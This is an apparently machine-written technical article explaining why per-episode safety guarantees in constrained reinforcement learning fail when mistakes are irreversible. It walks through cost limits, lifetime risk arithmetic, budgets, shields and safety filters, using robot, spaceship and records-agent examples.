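# Why episodic safety guarantees break down when AI mistakes cannot be undone

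## What an episodic safety guarantee promises

An episodic safety guarantee is a mathematical bound on the average harm that a learning system causes during one run of a task. Such guarantees come from safe reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that studies how a program can learn by trial and error while staying within limits set by its designers. Researchers have developed them with driving, robotics, healthcare and large language models in mind. Each run, or episode, begins in a start state and ends after a fixed number of steps, and the environment then resets for the next one. This describes a simulator or a board game reasonably well, but not what happens after a vehicle crashes or the only copy of a file is deleted.

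### The model and its cost limit

*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes the basic loop between a learner, called the agent, and whatever it acts on, called the environment. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a policy that earns as much total reward as possible.

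A Markov decision process (MDP) describes this loop mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that state $s'$ comes next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

The model of an episodic process includes a return to the start, whatever happened during the episode. *Deep SPI* (2025) formally defines such a process using a special reset state that yields no reward. An episode is the history up to the first arrival in that state. An equivalent definition uses several terminal states, each of which leads back to the initial state with probability one.

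A constrained MDP adds a second number, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a limit $d$ on how much of it the agent may run up. For an episode of $H$ steps from start state $s_1$, Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, state the problem in a form equivalent to this:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_r^{\pi}(s_1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_c^{\pi}(s_1)\le d,$$

$$V_r^{\pi}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big],\qquad V_c^{\pi}(s_1)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} c(s_h,a_h)\Big].$$

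In words: among all policies $\pi$ whose expected total cost per episode is at most $d$, find the one with the highest expected total reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ stands for an average over all the ways an episode could go under the policy. A single episode may cost far more than $d$ if enough others cost less. (Designers can instead limit the probability of a high total, or the cost of each step.)

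### What the theorems state

The agent usually starts out ignorant of the probabilities $P$ and has to learn them over $K$ episodes, using a policy $\pi_k$ in episode $k$. Liu and colleagues keep two accounts of how that goes:

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_r^{*}-V_r^{\pi_k}\big),\qquad \text{CV}(K)=\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(V_c^{\pi_k}-d\big)\Big]_+ .$$

Regret is the amount by which the agent's total reward falls short of a reference policy's. The reference policy here is the best one that respects the limit, and its value is $V_r^{*}$. CV is the total constraint violation, and the subscript $+$ means that a negative total counts as zero. Cautious episodes can cancel dangerous ones in this sum, as Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024). In a typical theorem, both totals grow more slowly than $K$ with high probability, so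 the average shortfall and the average violation per episode shrink towards zero.

Other theorems concern the policy the agent has at the end of training. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm needs on the order of $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, to return a policy that is within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$. If the returned policy may not exceed the limit at all, the number rises to the order of $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is how far below the limit the safest possible policy stays, so learning takes longer when $\zeta$ is small.

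A stricter kind of theorem also covers the learning period. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) shows how to keep the expected cost within the limit in every episode, with high probability, provided that the agent starts with a policy known to be safe. It builds on a method in which the agent chooses randomly between the safe policy and a new one at the start of each episode, then follows that choice to the end. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy costs at most 5, and the agent's pessimistic estimate of the new policy's cost is 20. The agent then picks the safe policy with probability 2/3 and the new one with probability 1/3, because $\tfrac23\cdot 5+\tfrac13\cdot 20=10$.

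So in one episode out of three, the agent runs a policy whose cost could, as far as it knows, be twice the limit, and the guarantee still holds. This lets the agent gather data on a policy before it knows the policy is safe. "With high probability" refers to the chance that the agent's estimates are accurate. The cost that the theorem bounds is still an average.

### Three working assumptions

Guarantees of this family lean on three assumptions: a reset follows each episode, costs add up, and the agent can make good its errors.

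A reset returns the agent and its surroundings to a start state without relying on the agent's own actions. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (Dai, 2022) describes an operator who replaces a robot's worn parts or clears its workspace. Software resets are often quick, but not always. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trains agents on mobile devices, where a complete reset, such as reinstalling the system image, takes several minutes. It therefore returns to the home screen after each episode and does a full reset only occasionally, so changes to files can carry over into the next episode. No local reset can take back a post on social media, because the post is outside the device.

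Because an episode's safety cost is the sum of the costs at each step, damage that goes on for years counts only for the steps left before the episode ends, unless the designer assigns the whole later loss to the action that caused it. Additive costs are still used for the newest agents. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) sets a budget for the cumulative safety cost of a language-model agent working on multi-step tasks. Before each step, the method estimates the risk of unusually high cost and compares it with what remains of the budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the method rejects it, returns to the safety state from before the action and tries another action. This protects against a permanent mistake only if the estimate is high enough for the method to reject the step beforehand.

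The assumption that errors can be repaired is the oldest of the three and the hardest to notice. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) observed that the guarantees of most exploration methods depend on a condition that amounts to "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and that this condition rarely holds in practical problems. The paper's example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash.

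Thirteen years later, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) found in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory still made this assumption, sometimes implicitly. Some work assumes periodic resets, or an environment in which every state stays reachable. Other work measures regret only from the agent's current state, so an agent that has already done irreparable damage still scores perfectly if it acts as well as possible from then on. Without the assumption, the agent faces what Plaut and colleagues call the Heaven or Hell problem, in which an untried action may be permanently good or permanently bad and the agent can find out only by trying it.

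### Environments with and without a way back

For example, a robot on a plateau beside a valley might have three states: the station, the rim and the valley floor. It can move back and forth between the station and the rim. It can also go from the rim down a steep slope to the valley floor, but it can't leave the valley floor once it gets there.

If a lift ran from the valley to the station, the robot could get from any state to any other. The environment would then be a communicating MDP, in which, for every pair of states, some policy leads from one to the other with positive probability. Without the lift, it is a multichain MDP, the general case, in which some states may be impossible to leave or return to. Yu and Heidt (2026) explain in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* that a poor decision can always be corrected later in a communicating MDP, whereas in a multichain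 MDP a policy may permanently commit the agent to a worse long-run outcome. They regard nearly any real system with irrevocable decisions as a multichain problem.

(Usage varies. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) notes a definition under which an MDP can be communicating and multichain at once, because it is enough that some policy splits the states into separate regions. A robot that simply stays wherever it is would do that even with the lift running. What matters for safety is whether a way back exists at all.)

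The difference shows up in the equations for the best long-run average reward, $g^*(s)$, that the agent can reach from state $s$. In the multichain case these values must satisfy

$$g^*(s)=\max_{a}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,g^*(s')$$

before immediate rewards come into play at all. Say the robot can earn 5 per step on the plateau and 1 per step in the valley, with a single payment of 100 for the descent. At the rim, turning back leads to a state worth 5 and descending leads to a state worth 1. The equation strikes out the descent, and the payment of 100 makes no difference, since over an endless future it averages out to nothing. With the lift in place $g^*$ is the same everywhere and the equation strikes out nothing. An agent that assumes a communicating world therefore skips exactly the test that would have kept it out of the valley.

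A reset returns the agent to a starting state even when none of its own actions could. Some theorems do without episodes and instead limit the long-run average cost of a single unbroken run, but they replace the reset with an assumption about the environment. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (Yu, Baek and Lee, 2026) proves bounds on regret and on violation that both grow no faster than about $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. It assumes a weakly communicating MDP, in which the agent can get from any state to any other, except possibly for some states that it eventually leaves for good under any policy. The paper leaves unclear whether a central step of the proof holds in multichain environments.

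### Irreversible, harmful, or past saving

An irreversible act, a harmful act, and a state from which harm can no longer be avoided can easily occur separately, but discussions of safety often treat them as the same thing.

Dai uses two kitchen examples to show that an irreversible change need not be harmful. Someone who drops a glass and has only glue cannot restore it, and that is a loss. Someone who stirs cream into coffee cannot undo that either, but wanted the result. Similarly, if the valley were as rewarding as the plateau, a one-way descent would not lower the robot's long-run reward. Reversible harm is just as common. For example, an agent might send a customer the wrong invoice and correct it within the hour. Whether an act is irreversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. A robot cannot replace its own worn joint, but a technician can.

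*A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a state from which failure is unavoidable with a small model of a spaceship hovering above the ground, where gravity grows stronger near the surface. The model has five states, and state 5 is the crash. In state 3 the ship can no longer climb back to states 1 and 2, but one thruster setting keeps it aloft indefinitely, so it is safe even though it has passed a point of no return. In state 4 the ship has not yet crashed, but no thruster setting can prevent a crash. States 1 to 3 make up what control theorists call the viability kernel, the set of states from which some course of action avoids failure for all time.

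*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) makes the same distinction in medicine. It defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome will follow whatever treatment the patient receives, and treats the outcome itself separately. The distinction is less sharp when chance plays a part. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues call a state viable if some policy avoids failure with high probability over a finite number of steps, because the random disturbances in their model make it impossible to guarantee safety indefinitely.

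Designers of a constrained MDP tend to attach the cost to the failure. If only the crash carries a cost and the episode ends in state 4, no cost is recorded, and the next episode begins with the ship back in state 1.

### An agent that deletes records

A company might let an agent manage its stored records. The agent can keep each batch of old files, delete it permanently, or ask the records manager what to do. The company pays monthly storage fees for each batch it keeps. Deleting a batch ends the fees, but the company may later need the records for something like a tax audit or a lawsuit. Nobody knows in advance which batches will be needed, though the company will learn more over time, such as when an audit closes or a customer files a complaint.

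The agent runs every night, and its developers treat each night as one episode. The agent starts each episode with the same instructions and an empty working memory. The storage system is not reset between episodes, so anything the agent deleted the night before stays deleted.

Without a backup, deletion is irreversible as soon as it happens. It is harmless if nobody ever asks for the batch, and perhaps most deletions will be like this. But suppose a court order for the files is already in the post when the agent deletes them. The company is then in the same position as the spaceship in state 4. The harm has not happened yet but can no longer be prevented, and the night's accounts show a saving.

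Even with an episodic guarantee, whoever has to approve this agent must answer several questions. How much total loss does a limit of $d$ per night permit over all the years the agent will run? Which of its actions cannot be undone, and how can anyone find out without trying them? If no reset will repair a mistake, what may the agent learn by itself, and when must it ask?

Deciding when to delete the batch requires judging how much it is worth to keep the files for another month in the hope of learning more, and how sure the agent should be that nobody will need them. Waiting also costs money and sometimes does damage of its own. A designer who builds such caution into the agent's objective must decide whether the agent should protect its own choices, the company's, or those of the people named in the files. The company may also find a better way of keeping records in a few years and discover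 only then that it can no longer switch.

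## Checking what the cost limit allows over a lifetime

A company that runs its records agent every night for ten years with a cost limit of $d$ per night allows that cost 3,650 times. To find out how much permanent loss this allows, whoever approves the agent has to check what the guarantee counts as a violation and then convert the permitted cost into a probability.

### Four promises about cost

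The total constraint violation defined earlier is a cancelling violation, in which cautious episodes pay for dangerous ones. If the subscript $+$ moves inside the sum, so that each negative term counts as zero, a cautious episode earns no credit. This gives hard violation, which some authors call strong violation:

$$\text{hard violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[V_c^{\pi_k}-d\big]_+ .$$

Suppose the limit is 0.1 and the agent alternates between policies with expected costs of 0 and 0.2. One episode is 0.1 below the limit and the next is 0.1 above it, so the cancelling violation is zero after any even number of episodes. The hard violation grows by 0.1 every second episode and reaches 50 after 1,000 episodes.

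Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, point out that a bound on the hard total also bounds the cancelling one, but the reverse does not hold in general. They prove that an agent can keep either total, along with its regret, to the order of $\sqrt K$, even if rewards and costs change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. The best earlier algorithm for this setting achieved only the order of $K^{3/4}$.

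The third promise gives up totals and covers each episode separately:

$$\Pr\big(V_c^{\pi_k}\le d\ \text{ for all } k\le K\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The fourth sets a threshold $\tau$ for every single action: $c(s_h^k,a_h^k)\le\tau$ at each step $h$ of each episode $k$. When an agent may break this rule while it learns, researchers add up the excesses, again without cancelling:

$$\text{step-wise violation}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big[c(s_h^k,a_h^k)-\tau\big]_+ .$$

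*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) describes step-wise limits as too cautious for some tasks. A drone can safely draw a lot of power for a moment, as long as it does not drain its battery. But a step-wise limit is not always tighter than an episode-wise one. The cost $c(s,a)$ is an average, so an action that destroys something once in a thousand tries, at a cost of 1, satisfies a threshold of 0.001. Over an episode of 100 steps, that threshold allows an expected cost of 0.1.

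### How many episodes may be unsafe

A bound on hard violation also limits the number of bad episodes. Müller and colleagues consider episodes in which the agent's policy breaks at least one constraint by $\varepsilon$ or more. Each adds at least $\varepsilon$ to the hard total for some constraint. If the totals grow no faster than about $K^{\alpha}$, there are at most about $K^{\alpha}/\varepsilon$ such episodes, and their share of all episodes is at most about $K^{\alpha-1}/\varepsilon$. When $\alpha$ is below 1, this share shrinks towards zero as $K$ grows. A bound on cancelling violation does not guarantee this, since the agent that alternates between 0 and 0.2 breaks its limit in half of all episodes, however large $K$ gets.

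How fast the share shrinks depends heavily on $\alpha$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ allow at most 1,000 unsafe episodes in the first 10,000. Müller and colleagues prove $\alpha=0.93$ for their own algorithm, and with the same $\varepsilon$ the bound on the share falls below 100% only after about $2\times10^{14}$ episodes. Their algorithm did much better in simulation. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, had already reached $\alpha=\tfrac12$, but for an agent that starts with a policy known to be safe.

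When harm is permanent, the number of unsafe episodes matters more than their share. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, increasing the total from 10,000 episodes to a million lowers the allowed share from 10% to 1% but raises the allowed number from 1,000 to 10,000.

Cancelling also happens in practice. Müller and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual algorithm on a small random problem in which reward and safety conflicted. The algorithm penalizes cost, raising the penalty when the agent exceeds the limit and lowering it when the agent stays under. Its policies swung back and forth across the limit and showed no sign of settling. On the measure that lets violations cancel, it still scored better than the new algorithm, whose policies did settle.

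Even the new algorithm does not keep every episode safe, and Müller and colleagues explain that no algorithm could in their setting. The agent knows neither the costs nor the transition probabilities, so it cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it at least once. They see this as a limitation of the model, not of their algorithm. If a reset follows, the agent can use what it learned in the next episode, but a single unsafe action may be enough to cause harm that no reset can undo.

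### What the stricter promises assume

An agent can avoid this impossibility if it knows something at the outset, usually a safe policy. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) gave the agent one strictly safe policy, whose expected cost $c^0$ is below the limit. The agent runs only this policy until even a pessimistic estimate of its cost falls below the midpoint between $c^0$ and the limit. From then on, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. With probability at least $1-\delta$, no episode's expected cost exceeds the limit.

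They also studied an agent that is given how low a safe policy's cost can be, but not such a policy itself. They proved that its total violation stays below a constant, however many episodes it runs. In this total, episodes under the limit cancel out episodes over it, so individual episodes can still go well over the limit.

Kitamura and colleagues extend the guarantee of safety in every episode to problems with a huge number of states, provided that rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on known features. Their agent returns to the safe policy only while it is unsure of that policy's cost. In a one-step version of the problem, they prove that the number of these returns grows only with the logarithm of $K$. The regret bound is inversely proportional to the safe policy's margin below the limit, so a barely safe policy makes learning slow. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*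 (2026) applies the random choice between a safe policy and a new one, described earlier, to several limits at once.

The records agent has an obvious safe policy, which is to keep every batch, but there may be no obvious safe policy for driving a car on an unfamiliar road or treating a patient with an unfamiliar illness.

Researchers can keep violations small even without knowing a safe policy in advance. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) presents FlexDOME, a method that tightens the limit by a safety margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent gathers data. It requires only that a strictly safe policy exists. Hard violation stays constant, apart from logarithmic factors, as episodes accumulate, but regret grows on the order of $T^{5/6}$ over $T$ episodes, faster than in less cautious methods. The paper uses the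 hard measure partly because of applications like automated anaesthesia, where a few severe violations may cause irreversible harm that later caution cannot make up for.

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on single actions and likewise assumes only that some safe policy exists from the start state. Its algorithm, SVAE, exceeds the threshold by a total of order $\sqrt K$ while it learns. The total is far smaller if the cost of every unsafe action is clearly above the threshold.

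SVAE defines an action as safe if its own cost is within the threshold and every state it might lead to also offers a safe action. This definition is applied backwards from the end of the episode, where every state counts as safe. On the last step, an action therefore counts as safe even if it takes a spaceship into state 4, where a crash is certain but has not happened yet.

### From a cost limit to a lifetime risk

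All four promises take the limit as given, so the next thing to check is its size. Suppose every permanent loss adds at least $L$ to the cost of the episode in which it happens. An episode with expected cost $V_c$ then has a chance of permanent loss of at most $V_c/L$. Adding this up over $K$ episodes gives

$$\text{lifetime risk}\;\le\;\frac{K\,d+\text{cancelling violation}}{L},$$

plus $\delta$ if the guarantee itself may fail with that probability. Cancelling does no harm to this bound, because it depends only on the total.

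Most of the methods described so far are meant to shrink the second term, but the first term grows with every episode even if the agent never breaks a rule. With $d=0.01$ and $L=1$, the first term reaches 1 after 100 episodes, after which the bound no longer rules anything out.

If the chance of permanent loss in each episode is $p$, given that none has happened yet, the chance of getting through $K$ episodes without one is exactly $(1-p)^K$. At 1% per episode, the chance of surviving 1,000 episodes is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004.

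| Chance of permanent loss per episode | Survival after 100 episodes | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The agent that alternates between 0 and 0.2 shows how little the type of violation matters here. If a permanent loss costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, its chance of surviving ten episodes is $0.8^5$, or 33%. An agent that stays at exactly 0.1 in every episode has no violation of any kind, and its chance is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. (Since survival chances multiply where costs add, regret for such problems can also be defined on a product.)

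A designer can also start from an acceptable lifetime risk $R$ and work backwards:

$$p=1-(1-R)^{1/K}\approx \frac{R}{K}.$$

A lifetime risk of 1% over 1,000 episodes allows about 0.00001 per episode. Dividing the lifetime risk $R$ by the number of episodes $K$ keeps the total risk within $R$ even if one hidden fault makes losses in different episodes occur together, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. If the records agent runs every night for ten years, a 1% lifetime risk allows about 0.000003 per night. If it deletes 50 batches a night, each deletion may carry a risk of about 0.00000005.

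Testing alone can hardly confirm a risk this small. To show with 95% confidence that the risk per episode is below 0.00001, a developer would need about 300,000 independent test episodes without a loss. That may be feasible in a good simulator, but the test would take more than 800 years on the company's only copy of its files.

The calculation also depends on $L$ being correct. If the designer has not attributed a later loss to the deletion that caused it, the deletion's recorded cost is zero, and so is the risk calculated from it.

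### How discounting hides late harm

Many constrained problems have no fixed end. To keep the sum finite, designers multiply the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, for example, limit the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma_c^{\,t}\,c(s_t,a_t).$$

With a discount factor of $\gamma_c=0.99$, a permanent loss that costs 1 at step 0 counts as 0.37 if it happens at step 100, and as 0.00004 at step 1,000. A policy that is certain to cause the loss therefore meets a limit of 0.1 if the loss comes at step 230 or later. Raising the discount factor to 0.9999 moves this point to about step 23,000.

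Discounting can make sense as a way to model how long the agent will run. If the process has a 1% chance of stopping after each step, the discounted cost of a single loss is the probability that the loss happens before the process stops. A discount factor of 0.99 then describes a system that runs for about 100 steps on average, which may suit a robot that completes short errands but not an agent that makes 50 deletions a night for ten years.

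When the limit is exactly zero, any positive chance of a loss, however late, pushes the discounted sum over the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for a zero limit wherever an agent must never enter an unsafe state. A positive limit permits some violations, and its size reflects what the paper calls an arbitrary notion of "acceptable risk". Algorithm designers may even choose the limit to make training go smoothly, since agents need more violations to make progress in some tasks than in others.

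### In defence of additive costs

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues object in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a constrained MDP can still permit rare but catastrophic failures in individual runs. They are right, but adding up expected costs is not the reason it permits them, so the objection does not show that such sums are the wrong tool for permanent harm.

Suppose failure is a state that the agent never leaves. Entering it costs 1, and nothing else costs anything, including staying there. The total cost of a run is then 1 if the agent ever fails and 0 otherwise, so

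$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}c_t\Big]=1\cdot\Pr(\text{failure})+0\cdot\Pr(\text{no failure})=\Pr(\text{failure}).$$

A limit of 0.01 on this undiscounted sum, applied once to the agent's whole life, caps its lifetime risk at 1%. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) defines safety in essentially this way, as an upper limit on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

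The problem arises when a designer divides the agent's lifetime into 1,000 episodes and applies the limit of 0.01 to each. Every episode starts with a new budget, but the agent's surroundings don't reset. The division also explains why a ship in state 4 can end an episode at no cost. If the lifetime were not divided, the total cost would include the crash that follows.

So an additive cost can express a limit over one lifetime if the designer gives catastrophe its own cost signal, adds it up without discounting, and never refills the budget. The designer still has to choose the limit. Oh et al. want it to be exactly zero, which they describe as a special case of the constrained MDP. A limit of zero would bar the records agent from any deletion that has even a remote chance of destroying something the company will need, which is probably every deletion.

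If nobody knows how long the agent will run, the limits for single episodes have to shrink quickly enough that their sum stays finite. For example, a rule could allow a risk of $R/(k(k+1))$ in episode $k$, since these amounts add up to the lifetime risk $R$. With $R=1\%$, the first episode may carry a risk of 0.5%, the tenth about 0.009%, and the thousandth about 0.000001%. An agent under this rule takes nearly all its risk in the early episodes, when it knows least. Dividing the risk equally over a fixed term avoids this, but the agent must then stop taking risks when the term ends.

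### Constraints on probability

One way to repair an episodic guarantee is to limit the probability of unsafe behavior instead of its expected amount. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to stay inside a safe set for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. The paper notes that a limit on a suitable cumulative cost can imply this constraint, but the two are not equivalent.

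For example, suppose each step outside the safe set has a cost of 1. The expected cost is then the expected number of such steps, and the chance of at least one is never greater than that number. A limit of 0.01 on the expected cost therefore keeps the chance at or below 1%. But keeping the chance at 1% doesn't keep the expected cost within 0.01. A robot that leaves the safe set in 1% of episodes, and stays outside for 50 steps each time, has an expected cost of 0.5. A designer who uses the cumulative version would reject this robot, although it meets the 1% target.

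Mestres and colleagues therefore work with the probability directly. They used their method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, although these practical versions did not meet all of the theorems' assumptions. In theory, their guarantee covers $K$ updates of the policy with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, where $\bar\delta$ is the chance of a bad estimate at each update. With $\bar\delta=0.0001$, that probability is at least 95% for 500 updates. Reducing $\bar\delta$ requires few extra test runs, since the number needed per update grows only with the logarithm of $1/\bar\delta$. But the constraint still applies to one episode at a time. If $\delta$ is 1% and the agent runs for 1,000 episodes, the same arithmetic applies as in the previous sections.

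### Budgets that remember

A second repair adds the cost already spent to the agent's state. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require that the running total never exceed a budget $B$:

$$\Pr\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{k}c_t\le B\ \text{ for all } k\le H\Big)=1.$$

Their example is a car that has to reach another city on the fuel in its tank. It must stay within that limit on every trip, not just on average. They show that a policy can satisfy a limit on expected cost, or on the probability of high cost, and still exceed this kind of limit by any amount.

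An agent that doesn't track how much cost it has already incurred must either be too careful or risk exceeding the budget. McMahan and Zhu replace each state $s$ with a pair of the state and the running total, and allow an action only if the total would stay within the budget whatever cost the action incurs. Ordinary learning methods then work on the enlarged problem.

Choosing the best actions under a strict budget is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. This is because the problem includes the knapsack problem, picking the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag of limited capacity, as a special case. With two or more budgets, even finding a policy that stays within all of them is NP-hard. The task becomes manageable if costs come in coarse units, or if the agent may exceed the budget by a small, fixed amount.

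*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies a simpler version in which each step does either one unit of damage or none, and the agent may never do more than $\Delta$ units in total. In the paper's example, going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, while going right ends the run. The best policy goes left $\Delta$ times and then right. A policy based only on the present state can't take past damage into account, so the only safe policy of this kind goes right immediately and earns the least.

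Such a counter works for damage that builds up, such as wear on a machine or fuel from a tank. It is much less use against a single catastrophe, because it shows no damage at all until the catastrophe has happened. For that case, the designer can set $\Delta=0$ and use another result in the same paper. Castellano and colleagues define the minimal budget $k_*(s,a)$ as the number of units an agent must have left to take action $a$ in state $s$ and be sure of never running out. It satisfies

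$$k_*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[\mathbf 1_d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k_*(s',a')\Big],$$

where the maximum covers every state $s'$ that could come next, and $\mathbf 1_d$ is 1 if damage is possible on the way there and 0 otherwise.

If the spaceship's crash counts as one unit of damage, every action in state 4 has a minimal budget of 1, since they all lead to the crash. In state 3, the thruster setting that keeps the ship aloft has a minimal budget of 0, and a setting that lets it sink to state 4 has a minimal budget of 1. An agent with a budget of 0 therefore rejects the sinking setting in state 3, before any damage occurs.

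The formula ignores how likely each outcome is, so a one-in-a-billion crash counts as much as a certain one. Using the formula also requires knowing which outcomes are possible. Castellano and colleagues show how to compute the budgets from an approximate model, but that model may omit outcomes the agent has never encountered.

### Shields and safety filters

A shield restricts the actions that a learning agent may take. The one that Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall built for their lifetime constraint keeps track of risk itself, and not of damage done. Each state carries a number $q$, the highest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that the agent may still run. When the agent acts, it assigns a new number $\alpha(s')$ to each state that could come next, subject to two conditions:

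$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q,\qquad \alpha(s')\ge\beta(s').$$

Here $\beta(s')$ is an upper estimate of the risk that remains in $s'$ even if the agent acts as safely as it can from then on. It is 1 if $s'$ is unsafe.

Suppose the agent has a budget of $q=0.01$ and takes an action that fails outright with probability 0.005. The risk of failure uses up $0.005\times1$ of the budget. The remaining 0.005 covers the cases in which the agent survives, which have probability 0.995, so its new budget if it survives is $0.005/0.995$, or about 0.00503. The agent has lost about half of its budget even though it was unharmed, whereas an episodic limit would have reset the budget to 0.01 for the next episode.

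The agent can also shift risk between branches. If an action leads to a storm or to calm weather with equal probability, the agent may assign a risk of 0.02 to the storm and none to the calm, as long as it can be perfectly safe in the calm, because the average is still 0.01. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the shielded problem respects the lifetime limit, both during and after training. But to build the shield, the designer must already know the probability that each action leads to each state, at least in the parts of the model that matter for safety.

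PROSH also gives the agent a risk budget, but it removes the need for a known model by using a learned estimate of future cost, called a critic. When the planned actions would use too much of the budget, the method mixes in the action with the lowest estimated cost. The guarantee during training therefore depends on the critic's accuracy, and the critic may be badly wrong about states the agent has seldom visited. PROSH also goes back to discounted cost, so a late catastrophe can again count for little.

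A safety filter checks each action the agent proposes and replaces it if necessary. The check has to cover more than the next state. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes states that satisfy all constraints now from states where a given policy will keep satisfying them. State 4, for example, satisfies all constraints now, but no policy will keep satisfying them from there.

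Oh and colleagues build their filter around what is effectively the viability kernel. An action counts as safe if every state it could lead to lies in this set. A perfect filter passes safe actions unchanged and replaces all others with safe ones, so in state 3 it would step in only when the ship was about to sink.

Oh and colleagues prove that a perfect filter need not make an agent learn badly. Filters have that reputation because an agent that keeps running into the filter may never find out what works. With a perfect filter, the agent never leaves the safe set during training, and any learning method that would converge without the filter also converges with it. The best policy the agent can learn gets as much reward in the long run as the best policy that never fails. In their tests on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, the filtered agents had no violations during training and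 ended up performing at least as well as unfiltered agents.

The theorem assumes that every run starts inside the safe set, that the environment's rules do not change over time, and that a perfect filter exists. The last assumption is the most demanding, because whoever builds the filter must know where the safe set ends. For the spaceship, the builder must know in advance that there is no way back up from state 4. For the records agent, the only replacement for a deletion that is certain to be safe is keeping the batch. Unless someone can specify which batches will never be needed again, the filter will keep them all and the company will go on paying the storage fees.

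## Finding out which actions cannot be undone

A limit on lifetime risk only works if somebody can trace each permanent loss back to the action that caused it. If the rules of the environment are known, a designer can calculate which actions cause permanent losses. For most agents, nobody has written the rules down, and testing an action by taking it and then trying to undo it could itself cause a permanent loss. Robotics researchers have tried to estimate, before the agent acts, the chance that it could return to its earlier state. Software developers have more recently started sorting an agent's tools by how well someone can reverse their effects.

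### The probability of getting back

Moldovan and Abbeel proposed a test that needs no list of dangerous actions. The agent has a home state $s_0$, and at an unpredictable time $T$ an operator calls it back. A policy passes if the agent could then get home with at least a set probability $\delta$ (here $\delta$ is a chance of success, whereas in the previous section it was a chance of failure):

$$\max_{\pi_r}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{agent reaches } s_0 \text{ from } S_T \text{ under } \pi_r)\big]\ \ge\ \delta .$$

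$S_T$ is the agent's state when it is called back, and $\pi_r$ is the policy it uses to return. The average is taken over both chance and the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works.

Suppose the robot on the plateau assigns a 90% probability to the valley having a working lift. If a policy is certain to take the robot down before the call, its return probability is 0.9. If the policy has only a 5% chance of doing so, its return probability is $0.95\times1+0.05\times0.9=0.995$, which is enough for $\delta=0.99$.

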